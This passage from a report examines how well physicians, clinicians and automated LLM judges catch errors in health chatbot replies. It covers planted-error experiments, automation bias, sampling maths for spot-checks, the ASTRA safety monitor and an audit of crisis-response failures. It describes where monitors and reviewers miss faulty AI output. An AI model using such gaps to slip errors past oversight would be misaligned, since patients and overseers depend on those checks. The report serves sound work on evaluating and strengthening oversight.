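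Nobody can now repeat the Woebot trial on the original product. The generative version was never generally available, and HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company would retire the Woebot app on 30 June 2025, five weeks after the trial was published.

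## Experiments on how well people catch errors in AI drafts

Staff corrected 13 of Therabot's replies, but nobody knows how many faulty ones they overlooked. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need text with known errors, which they usually plant themselves. The best of these experiments have doctors check AI drafts of messages to patients. Studies of people who read chatbot conversations mostly measure whether the readers agree with each other, rather than how many errors they catch.

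Doctors checking AI drafts and coaching staff reviewing chatbot transcripts both read short, fluent answers to laypeople's health questions, and most of the answers are sound. Staff should be more thorough because they only have to look for faults, while a doctor with a full inbox wants to get a reply out. But doctors know more medicine than most coaching staff, and they usually judge one message at a time. Staff have to remember what the chatbot wrote on Monday to notice that Thursday's advice contradicts it. The results for doctors are therefore a reason to doubt that staff catch most errors, but a service can't assume the same figures apply to its own staff.

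### Four planted errors in a simulated inbox

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general remarks about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

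Of 20 doctors who reviewed AI drafts, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor corrected all four. Still, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

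Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. For each error, at least four others edited the draft but left the error in. A service that treats edits as proof of careful reading would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

The experiment tested only 20 doctors on four errors, so its estimates are rough. Thirteen misses in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 43% to 82%. Every doctor also worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply.

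Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less attentive because most of the drafts were sound (22% were faulty). Therabot's staff corrected only about one reply in 2,000, so they may have become even less attentive. If they caught a third of the inappropriate replies, as the doctors did, their 13 corrections would imply about 39 such replies, or one in 700.

### Automation bias in reading scans

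Missed errors alone don't prove automation bias, because people also miss errors in text written by people. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change only the machine's advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and asked them to place each in one of the standard categories that guide the next step in care. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists placed correctly:

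| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience helped, but this group's accuracy still fell by almost half.

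These figures overstate the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions probably raised the radiologists' accuracy above what they would have managed alone. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes compared the same ten breast-screening readers with and without AI, using 60 cases. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A transcript reviewer could similarly miss a bad reply if a filter highlights suspicious replies but leaves that one unmarked.

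Experienced readers are sometimes not misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans in which the AI had marked some harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks but only 23% with them, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

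Training may not fully protect doctors from errors in AI advice. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's advice on patient cases. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A reviewer can check a melatonin dose against a leaflet in seconds, but has to search the literature to find out that a trial of 1,400 office workers never took place. If people also defer this way when reviewing transcripts, they will miss the invented trial more often than the wrong dose.

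### One hundred drafts, one physician and two automated judges

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used real drafts from Stanford Health Care instead of drafts with planted errors. One automated judge received the patient's message, the draft and information from the patient's record. A second also received up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. A physician then checked 100 of the drafts against a list of 59 types of error.

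Of the 100 drafts, the physician flagged 57, the first judge 43 and the second 36. The team deliberately took about half of the 100 from drafts that an automated check had flagged, so 57% is not the error rate of Stanford's drafts as a whole. In the full set of 1,570, the two judges flagged 22% and 20%.

The second judge flagged fewer drafts than the first but agreed with the physician more often. It assigned exactly the same set of errors as the physician to 50 of the 100 drafts, including those where both found none, compared with 33 for the first judge. But it flagged only 36 drafts, while the physician flagged 57, so it missed at least 21 of the physician's, and more if the physician had passed any of the 36.

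The physician and the judges also differed in the kinds of faults they found. The physician found faults in clinical reasoning in 54 drafts and in communication in 16, while the second judge found them in 36 and 32 respectively. The judges often missed breaches of the clinics' working practices, some of which staff had never written down. A coaching service with unwritten rules about when to refer a user to a doctor would have the same problem with an automated judge.

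### How disagreement changes an error rate

A single physician made all 57 flags, and another might have flagged far fewer or far more. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care doctors rated replies written by AI and by health professionals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is almost none, their agreement was 0.11 on information quality and 0.01 on whether the draft was usable.

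Mental health replies are no easier to rate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports agreement of 0.09 to 0.30 among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI replies using the same instructions. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each psychiatrist had a coherent but different view of good care.

The share of replies that a reviewer flags depends on the reviewer as well as the chatbot:

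share flagged = share faulty × sensitivity + share sound × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are faulty, a true error rate of 2%, and three reviewers read all of them:

| Reviewer | Faulty replies flagged, of 20 | Sound replies flagged, of 980 | Error rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 14 | 10 | 2.4% |
| Strict | 18 | 49 | 6.7% |

The moderate reviewer's rate is nearly right only because missed errors and false alarms roughly cancel out. If the strict reviewer read the replies before a change to the system prompt and the lenient one read them afterwards, errors would seem to have fallen by 90% even if the chatbot were making as many as before. A service that wants to measure a remedy's effect should have the same people read replies from before and after the change in mixed order, without knowing which are which.

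The results also depend on the rule for combining reviewers' verdicts, as they did with COACH's two developers. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a tool that lists likely omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one of two clinicians confirmed 56% of the tool's 250 suggestions, but both confirmed only 28%.

Adding reviewers averages out random differences between them but not consistent ones. In the psychiatrists' study, average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so a mean would represent a standard that none of them held. Clearer criteria may help more. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. In an early round, clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect rated. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 in the later round. But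 when clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The clinicians who rated conversations for Mock and colleagues also struggled to agree on how to balance approaches to safety, even after two training sessions.

### Missing statements and unseen data

Omissions may be particularly hard to identify, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, because nothing in the text shows that something is missing. A reviewer can question a wrong dose when they read it, but to notice a missing warning, they have to work out what the reply should have contained.

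The inbox experiment does not clearly confirm this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the doctors in the experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But the experiment included only four errors, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Automated judges detect added or altered statements much more reliably than omissions. Fox, who works for an AI evaluation company, and colleagues gave judges the transcript of a consultation and had them score a sound and a flawed version of the doctor's note separately. When the flawed version contained an added or altered statement, the judges ranked it below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When it lacked a fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A service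 that uses a judge to choose which replies people review may therefore never show them the ones with omissions.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Human reviewers could try the same method. For example, before reading a reply about melatonin, they would write down that it should give the dose and warn people on blood thinners.

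False statements about a user's data are also difficult to catch because a reviewer who can't see the data, like COACH's specialists, can't check them. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record which stated that the patient's diabetes medication had been increased because the diabetes was getting worse. This would have looked like an ordinary clinical decision to anyone who read only the summary. One rater checked the full record and found that the dose went up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the blood test that would show a worsening had not yet been done.

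### Where review improved drafts

Other studies are more favourable to human review. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing an AI draft, and by telling the AI how to revise its draft. Other doctors in the group rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. Both kinds of AI-assisted answer scored higher for accuracy, completeness and safety. Raters judged 14 answers written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 edited drafts and 5 drafts revised by instruction.

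The doctors corrected some real mistakes. One draft contained the claim that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, although surgeons do use needles for some steps. Another contained advice to fast for six hours, when two are enough under local anaesthetic.

But the study compared doctors who had AI drafts with doctors who had none. It didn't include unchecked drafts, so it can't show how much the checking contributed. The doctors edited only 34 of the 144 drafts in the direct-editing condition, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the drafts. They also admitted leaving in advice that differed from their own if it was "not completely wrong". One left in advice to wait a week before hair washing, although the doctor's own advice was two weeks.

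Review works better when errors are easy to recognise. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's errors usually read as smoothly as the rest of the reply.

Doctors also seem less trusting in real clinics than in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few AI drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. At Stanford, they used 132 of 1,570 drafts. Chen and colleagues' second judge counted 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused draft, so the clinicians seem to have picked the better ones.

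A few subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. The increases were about one percentage point or less, a difference that one or two drafts could produce. Staff who read transcripts cannot discard a reply the way clinicians can discard a draft, because the user already has it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that specialists copied the assessments of a chatbot that had interviewed their patients beforehand. Their notes were nearly indistinguishable from those of specialists who worked without the chatbot. However, the trial looked for copying in general and did not test what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

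In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI drafts of 24 reports, but they saved no review time because they still had to verify everything.

### Aids for reviewers

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that directs reviewers' attention to possible errors in medical summaries. It highlights unsupported sentences in red and important source sentences that the summary seems to have left out in blue. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, reviewers found 50% of omissions without the tool and 79% with it, and reviews took no longer with the tool.

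The 79% includes omissions that the tool surfaced. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60%, an increase that could be due to chance, and all three clinicians were co-authors. On longer documents, the tool highlighted 62% to 72% of the source sentences, so the reviewer still has to read most of the source.

A link to a source makes a claim checkable, but the reviewer still has to find the relevant passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) therefore tests whether models can support their claims with exact quotations, which a program can match against the source. It did not measure whether quotations help human reviewers. In the sleep app, a review screen could make both errors obvious by showing the leaflet's sentence about 2 mg beside the recommended dose, and the week's diary entries beside the claim about five bad nights.

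AI-written explanations are less promising. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Dratsch suggested showing how confident the system is and making users feel accountable for their decisions, but did not test either in the mammography experiment.

Planting errors is a way to measure how well reviewers catch them, and it may also keep reviewers alert. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers inserted up to seven errors into each of a set of radiology reports, and radiologists who didn't know the number logged every error they noticed. They logged an average of 4.2 errors in reports with five to seven insertions, and a total of only 3 errors across 32 readings of reports with none. Some of the logged errors may not have been the inserted ones. The radiologists still did far better than the inbox result, perhaps because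 their only task was to find errors. This gives some hope that staff who read transcripts can also catch errors.

A coaching service could do the same by adding faulty replies, written for the test and never sent to users, to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 12 of 30, the service can estimate its own staff's sensitivity to its own kinds of error at roughly 40%. It would need to include difficult cases, such as missing warnings and false claims about a user's diary, because a test made up of obvious errors would overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. It should also include correct replies that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

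### A law that relies on professional review

Illinois legally requires professional review for some uses of AI in therapy. *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and supporting tasks such as keeping records, but remains fully responsible for the output. If the AI supports work on a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's purpose and give consent.

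The act bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may produce treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

Reviewing messages after a therapy chatbot has sent them would not make it legal under these rules, because the chatbot would already have communicated with the client. Therabot's arrangement would therefore probably break the law if a company offered it to the public in Illinois as therapy. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for research.

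The act exempts peer support, religious counselling, and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve mental or behavioural health. A chatbot that explains sleep habits may fall outside that definition, but one that comforts a user about a divorce is harder to classify.

The act sets no standard for the quality of a professional's review, such as a minimum time, access to source data or a test with planted errors. A therapist could meet the requirement by glancing at every faulty treatment plan and approving it. Most of the doctors in the inbox experiment similarly approved a reply that missed a blood clot. The act does make a named professional answerable for the result, which may encourage closer reading. For patient messages, Sharma and colleagues suggest a cheaper system in which trained nurses or counsellors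 check the AI's answers and pass only risky or unclear ones to a doctor. In Illinois, a licensed therapist would still have to approve every treatment plan.

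## How many errors a spot-check can find, and what automated screening adds

Reviewers miss many of the errors in the replies they read, and they leave most replies unread in a spot-check. How many errors a spot-check can find depends on the sample size, how common errors are, and how the service picks the replies.

### The chance of finding one error

Suppose a share p of a chatbot's replies is faulty and a reviewer reads n replies picked at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being sound. If the replies are independent, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n, so:

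chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot makes one error per 2,000 replies, roughly the rate at which staff corrected Therabot, reviewers need to read about 6,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing an error. If they catch only a third of the errors they read, as the doctors in the inbox experiment did, they will catch an average of one error per 6,000 replies and need to read about 18,000 for the same chance of catching one.

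| Replies read | Time at 30 seconds each | Chance that the sample contains an error | Chance that reviewers who catch a third find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 5% | 2% |
| 500 | 4 hours | 22% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 17 hours | 63% | 28% |
| 6,000 | 50 hours | 95% | 63% |
| 18,000 | 150 hours | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A coaching service that reads 100 replies a week will therefore usually find nothing, whether its chatbot makes one error in 2,000 replies or none. Spot-checks work much better on common errors. If 2% of replies are faulty, reading about 150 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty reply. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors they read, they need about 450 replies for the same chance of catching one, which takes less than four hours.

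### What a clean sample rules out

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. The limit is the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) presented this "rule of three" to surgeons and credited it to the statistician Hanley. Surgeons had published series of keyhole operations in which no patient died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. By the rule, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. The approximation works for samples of more than about 30.

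In the Woebot trial, readers found no breach of their four rules in 2,207 replies. By the rule of three, the breach rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,207, or about 0.14%, which is about 1,360 breaches in a million replies from the same system. This limit assumes that the readers missed nothing. If they caught only a third of breaches, it would be three times as high, about 0.4%.

### Measuring errors and preventing them

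Finding one error in 6,000 replies shows that errors happen but gives only a rough idea of how often. The true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,100 to one in 240,000.

Showing that a remedy works takes far more reading. Suppose a new system prompt halves an error rate of one in 2,000. Reviewers would have to read more than 90,000 replies from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That would take over 1,500 hours. If the prompt instead cut errors from 10% to 5%, about 430 replies from each period would be enough, or seven hours' reading in all. Small studies can therefore show whether a remedy reduces common faults, such as the false patterns in COACH's replies, but not whether it reduces rare ones.

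Even an accurate estimate leaves the unread errors in place. If reviewers read random replies, the share of errors they catch is:

share of errors caught = share of replies read × reviewers' sensitivity

If a service sends 100,000 replies a day and one in 2,000 contains an error, it sends 50 faulty replies a day. Staff who read 6,000 replies a day and catch a third of the errors in them find one of the 50, and the other 49 users are left with faulty advice.

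A sample can still prevent harm indirectly. If the one error it finds came from a misprinted leaflet, correcting the leaflet stops every later error with the same cause. Finding the error doesn't help in this way if the model made up a dose once and never repeats it.

### Errors that cluster

The formulas assume that one faulty reply says nothing about the next, but errors often come in groups, like Woebot's three Spanish replies to a single user. A sample with many replies from few users therefore contains less information than its size suggests. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

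effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of replies per user and r is the correlation between replies to the same user, from 0 (none) to 1 (each user's replies are all sound or all faulty). Woebot's 81 users received about 27 generated replies each. Nobody has published r for this trial. If it were 0.1, for illustration, the 2,207 replies would be equivalent to about 610 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.14% to 0.5%. Researchers can also allow for clustering by resampling whole conversations when they calculate uncertainty, as *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* did.

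Errors also cluster by topic. Suppose 0.5% of replies mention a dose and 10% of those get it wrong, which makes one dose error per 2,000 replies. A random sample of 200 replies would include one reply about a dose on average, and would have about a 10% chance of containing a dose error. If staff instead searched for replies that mention a dose and read 200 of those, they would expect to find 20 errors.

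Such a weighted sample exaggerates the overall error rate unless the service gives each group its proper share:

overall rate = 0.005 × rate in dose replies + 0.995 × rate in all other replies

Suppose reviewers also read 1,000 of the other replies and find no errors. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the other replies could still be faulty, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.35%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in topics that nobody thought risky, so a service should keep part of its sample random.

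To detect factual drift, a reviewer has to see both the earlier and the later reply, so spot-checks for drift need to sample users rather than individual replies. A service that samples 1% of replies independently will pick both replies in only 1 of every 10,000 such pairs, while one that samples 1% of users and reads everything they received will see both in 1 of every 100. Reading whole conversations also shows how the chatbot responds after a user pushes back, which is when Mock and colleagues found more failures on diagnosis and medication.

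The disadvantage is more clustering. If 6,000 replies come from 120 users with 50 replies each, and r is again 0.1, they give only as much information as about 1,000 independent replies. A service may therefore want two samples, one of scattered replies to estimate the error rate and one of complete conversations to look for drift.

### ASTRA reads whole conversations

Software can read every reply, which avoids the sampling problem, but it makes mistakes of its own. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, a monitor that runs separately from the chatbot it checks. ASTRA gives GPT-5 a complete conversation and a list of definitions, and GPT-5 answers yes or no for each of eight kinds of risk.

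Four of these concern the user: thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting, and using the chatbot for an unintended purpose. The other four concern the chatbot: responding badly to thoughts of self-harm, responding badly to thoughts of harming others, flirting, and making rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks. ASTRA screens whole conversations because a short exchange may not show whether "I can't go on" is a figure of speech. However, a single warning sign is easier to overlook in a long conversation.

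Three clinicians wrote 100 artificial conversations to test ASTRA, about half with 15 to 30 turns and the rest with up to 60. They were asked to make half of the risks subtle, such as a user describing life as pointless. Two people rated each conversation using the same prompt as ASTRA, and a third settled disagreements.

ASTRA flagged every conversation in which the user showed thoughts of self-harm, and no others. It was less good at detecting bad chatbot responses to such thoughts. Its sensitivity for these responses was 0.74, which fits 17 of 23 conversations, and it raised no false alarms. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be from 0.54 to 0.90, and the specificity could be as low as 0.95.

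None of ASTRA's eight categories covers factual error, and Szoke and colleagues give "general fact finding" as an example of misuse by the user. ASTRA might therefore flag a question about melatonin but miss a wrong dose in the answer.

ASTRA and its human raters used the same definitions, which probably helped them agree, and bad replies written by clinicians as examples may be easier to recognise than real ones. Szoke and colleagues state that the results don't show ASTRA is ready for real services. They also suggest that a monitor, like a smoke detector, should perhaps err towards false alarms, provided the organisation can respond to them all.

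### How false alarms swamp reviewers

When errors are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real finds. Take the service with 100,000 replies a day, of which 50 are faulty, and a judge that catches 90% of errors:

| Judge's specificity | Faulty replies flagged | Sound replies flagged | Share of flags that are real errors | Time to read all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
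| 0.95 | 45 | About 5,000 | 0.9% | 42 hours a day |
| 0.99 | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% | 9 hours a day |
| 0.999 | 45 | About 100 | 31% | 1 hour a day |

At a specificity of 0.95, reviewers would read about 110 sound replies for every faulty one. If the service blocked flagged replies automatically instead, about 5,000 users a day would lose a good answer. Flagged replies are about 18 times as likely to be faulty as randomly chosen ones, so screening helps reviewers find more errors per hour. But after a hundred false alarms, a reviewer may miss a real error.

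A specificity of about 0.95 is realistic. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 1,285 real exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and a chatbot that answers questions about surgery. At least two physicians had already classified each exchange. The judge caught 322 of the 357 replies they considered wrong (90%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 they considered correct (5%).

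In that study, 87% of the judge's flags were right, because 28% of the replies were wrong. That 28% includes incomplete answers, gaps in the knowledge base and needless advice to seek emergency care, so it is not a hallucination rate. If the same judge screened a service with one error per 2,000 replies, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

Collaco and colleagues count a correct reply as the positive result, so their 94.6% sensitivity is the share of sound replies the judge passed, not the share of errors it caught. They calculated their margins of error as if each exchange were independent, but patients contributed more than 11 exchanges each on average, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The judge and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could make the judge more lenient towards the chatbot's mistakes.

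### How well judges recognise false statements

The Mayo Clinic judge had access to the passages the chatbot had retrieved and to a separate library of approved guidance. Many monitors lack such sources, and judges without them do much worse.

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested language models as judges of replies from mental health chatbots. Clinicians, administrators, patients and carers had labelled 4,418 replies and found hallucinations in 87 (2%). One example of such an error is a recommendation for "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that does not exist. The judges saw only the user's message and the reply. GPT-4o mini caught 9% of the hallucinations and GPT-5 caught 15%, but only 15% of GPT-5's hallucination flags were correct. GPT-5 caught 72% of omissions, but about three quarters of its omission flags were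 wrong.

Hussain and colleagues then had language models score each reply on narrower questions, such as whether a named drug seemed plausible or how much the reply hedged. They trained a conventional statistical program on the labelled examples to combine the scores. The combined method caught 67% of hallucinations, and 77% of its flags were correct.

That result looks less impressive under real conditions. The published figures are consistent with a test set in which half the replies were hallucinated. If so, the program wrongly flagged about one in five sound replies. At the original hallucination rate of 2%, only about 6% of the replies it flagged would be hallucinated. A version that used only simple text statistics, such as length, punctuation and hedging words, did almost as well, so the program may be detecting the style of faulty replies more than their content.

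People found the task hard too. Hussain and colleagues scored human raters from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct. The average was 0.54, even after the team removed raters who scored below 0.2. Licensed mental health providers averaged 0.43 and members of the public 0.67, though each group was small.

AI judges agree with people much better when they only have to compare a claim with a given text. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether cited evidence supported 300 medical claims and matched physicians 91% of the time. Most disagreements were over claims that required a small step of reasoning. In one example, the evidence was a recommendation against a drug if a measure of kidney function was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with a score of 72 needed no change of dose. Physicians accepted 82%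 of the claims that required such a step, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. In a coaching service, this strictness would cause false alarms on sensible advice.

Subtle factual changes are a harder test. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) had a language model play patients with known medical histories. Two human annotators and a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checked whether the simulated patients described their histories accurately. Nearly all the descriptions were accurate, so anyone who approved everything would have seemed reliable. The team therefore replaced 292 of the 1,786 medical facts with similar ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension".

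The judge's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.78 across all the facts but only 0.24 on the altered ones. The two people's agreement with each other on the altered facts was 0.30. A service that reported only the overall figure would hide how unreliable both the judge and human reviewers are on the errors that matter most.

This measure of agreement falls when most items belong to one category, and most of the altered facts were labelled inaccurate, so the low values don't mean that the judge missed three quarters of them. The judge and the people overlapped by 87% on the label "inaccurate". The judge was weakest at deciding which substitutions were close enough to accept. The study tested statements by simulated patients, not advice from a chatbot, but a health chatbot could easily confuse two similar conditions or drugs too.

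Other tests also had mixed results. *Faithful by Design* (2026) checked summaries of clinical trials using entailment scores, which estimate whether one text follows logically from another. The scores had essentially no correlation with the unsupported claims that human annotators found. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* found that six LLM judges agreed poorly with radiologists about hallucinations, missing real ones and flagging some that did not exist. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three leading models as judges of mental health conversations and concluded that none was reliable for grading safety.

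The judges that performed better had a source to check against and a clearly defined question. For a coaching app, this suggests giving the judge the approved leaflets and the user's diary.

### Correcting a judge's count

A judge's flags can still help to estimate an error rate if the service knows how often the judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. In terms of errors, it is:

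true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

People measure the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity) by labeling a set of replies that the judge has also graded. If the Mayo Clinic judge flagged 20% of next month's replies, the error rate corrected for these two rates would be about 17%.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If one reply in 2,000 is faulty, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5.04% of replies. If its specificity were 0.951, the same share of flags would imply one error in 600, and at 0.949, the formula would give a negative error rate. To measure specificity to within 0.001, people would have to check about 180,000 sound replies, which defeats the purpose of using a judge.

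Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same amount of human labelling alone. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both sound and faulty replies helps only if the error rate is between about 6% and 94%. A judge that is right 99% of the time helps once the error rate reaches about 1%. Their main test was predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none of the seven judges was good enough to help. So when errors are rare, a judge is useful for choosing which replies people read, but having people check a random sample is better for estimating the error rate.

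The correction remains valid if errors become more or less common, as long as the judge flags correct and incorrect replies at the same rates as before. A new underlying model could change those rates by making subtler mistakes, so the service should measure the rates again after switching models.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The developer of the mental health chatbot Ash has combined automated screening, targeted review and a random sample. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. They counted a conversation as a failure if it contained such signs and the user received no crisis resources.

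Ash has a classifier that displays crisis resources when it detects risk. A separate judge read each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier missed. In the September 2025 batch, a conversation counted as flagged if the judge flagged it in at least one of the four readings. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the team required three flags for the December batch.

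| Batch of 10,000 conversations | Sent to clinicians | Real signs of risk | No crisis resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, at least one flag in four | 276 | 45 | 3 |
| December, at least three flags in four | 68 | 35 | 0 |

The stricter rule cut the clinicians' reading by three quarters and raised the share of real cases in what they read from 16% to 51%. It would also have caught all three September failures, because the judge had flagged each at least three times.

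These reviews could not show what the judge had missed, so clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or classifier's results. They found six with signs of risk. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, and Ash had given crisis resources in every case.

By the rule of three, at most about 0.5% of all conversations were failures. But this limit is low mainly because few conversations involve any risk. Among people who showed signs of risk, the random sample contains six successes and no failures, so the failure rate could be as high as about 40%. The judge's sensitivity is also uncertain and could be as low as 54%.

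Most of the audit's authors work for Ash's developer, and it covered only users who had agreed to share their data. It also measured responses to self-harm, not factual accuracy. A judge that detects mentions of self-harm may do much worse at detecting a wrong dose or a false claim about a diary. The same design could be used to check for factual errors, but the audit's error rates would not apply to them.

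### A combined scheme

A coaching service could adapt this design as follows:

| Part | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A judge screens every reply against the leaflets and the user's data | How the share of flagged replies changes from week to week | The true error rate |
| People read the flagged replies and correct the errors | The share of flags that are right | Errors that the judge missed |
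| People read a random sample of unflagged replies | How common missed errors are | Very rare errors |
| People read a few complete conversations | Drift and contradictions | How often rare kinds of drift occur |
| Staff add test replies with known errors to the queue | The sensitivity of the judge and the reviewers | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged replies in one mixed queue, without seeing the judge's verdict. Otherwise they may skim the unflagged ones, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done.

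Suppose the service sends 100,000 replies a day, 50 of them faulty, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The judge flags 40 faulty replies and about 1,000 sound ones. Staff read all of these and a random 500 of the rest, which takes about 13 hours a day. If they recognise half of the errors they read, they correct about 20 a day. If they read the same number of replies at random, they would find about one error every two or three days.

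To estimate the total number of errors, the service has to count the two groups separately:

errors per day = errors among flagged replies + (unflagged replies / unflagged replies read) × errors found in that sample

Staff read 500 of the roughly 99,000 unflagged replies each day, so each error they find represents about 200. A single chance find can therefore multiply the day's estimate, so the service should combine results from many weeks. If reviewers recognise half of the errors they read, a month in which they find none in 15,000 replies is still compatible with up to 40 missed errors a day, as many as the judge catches.

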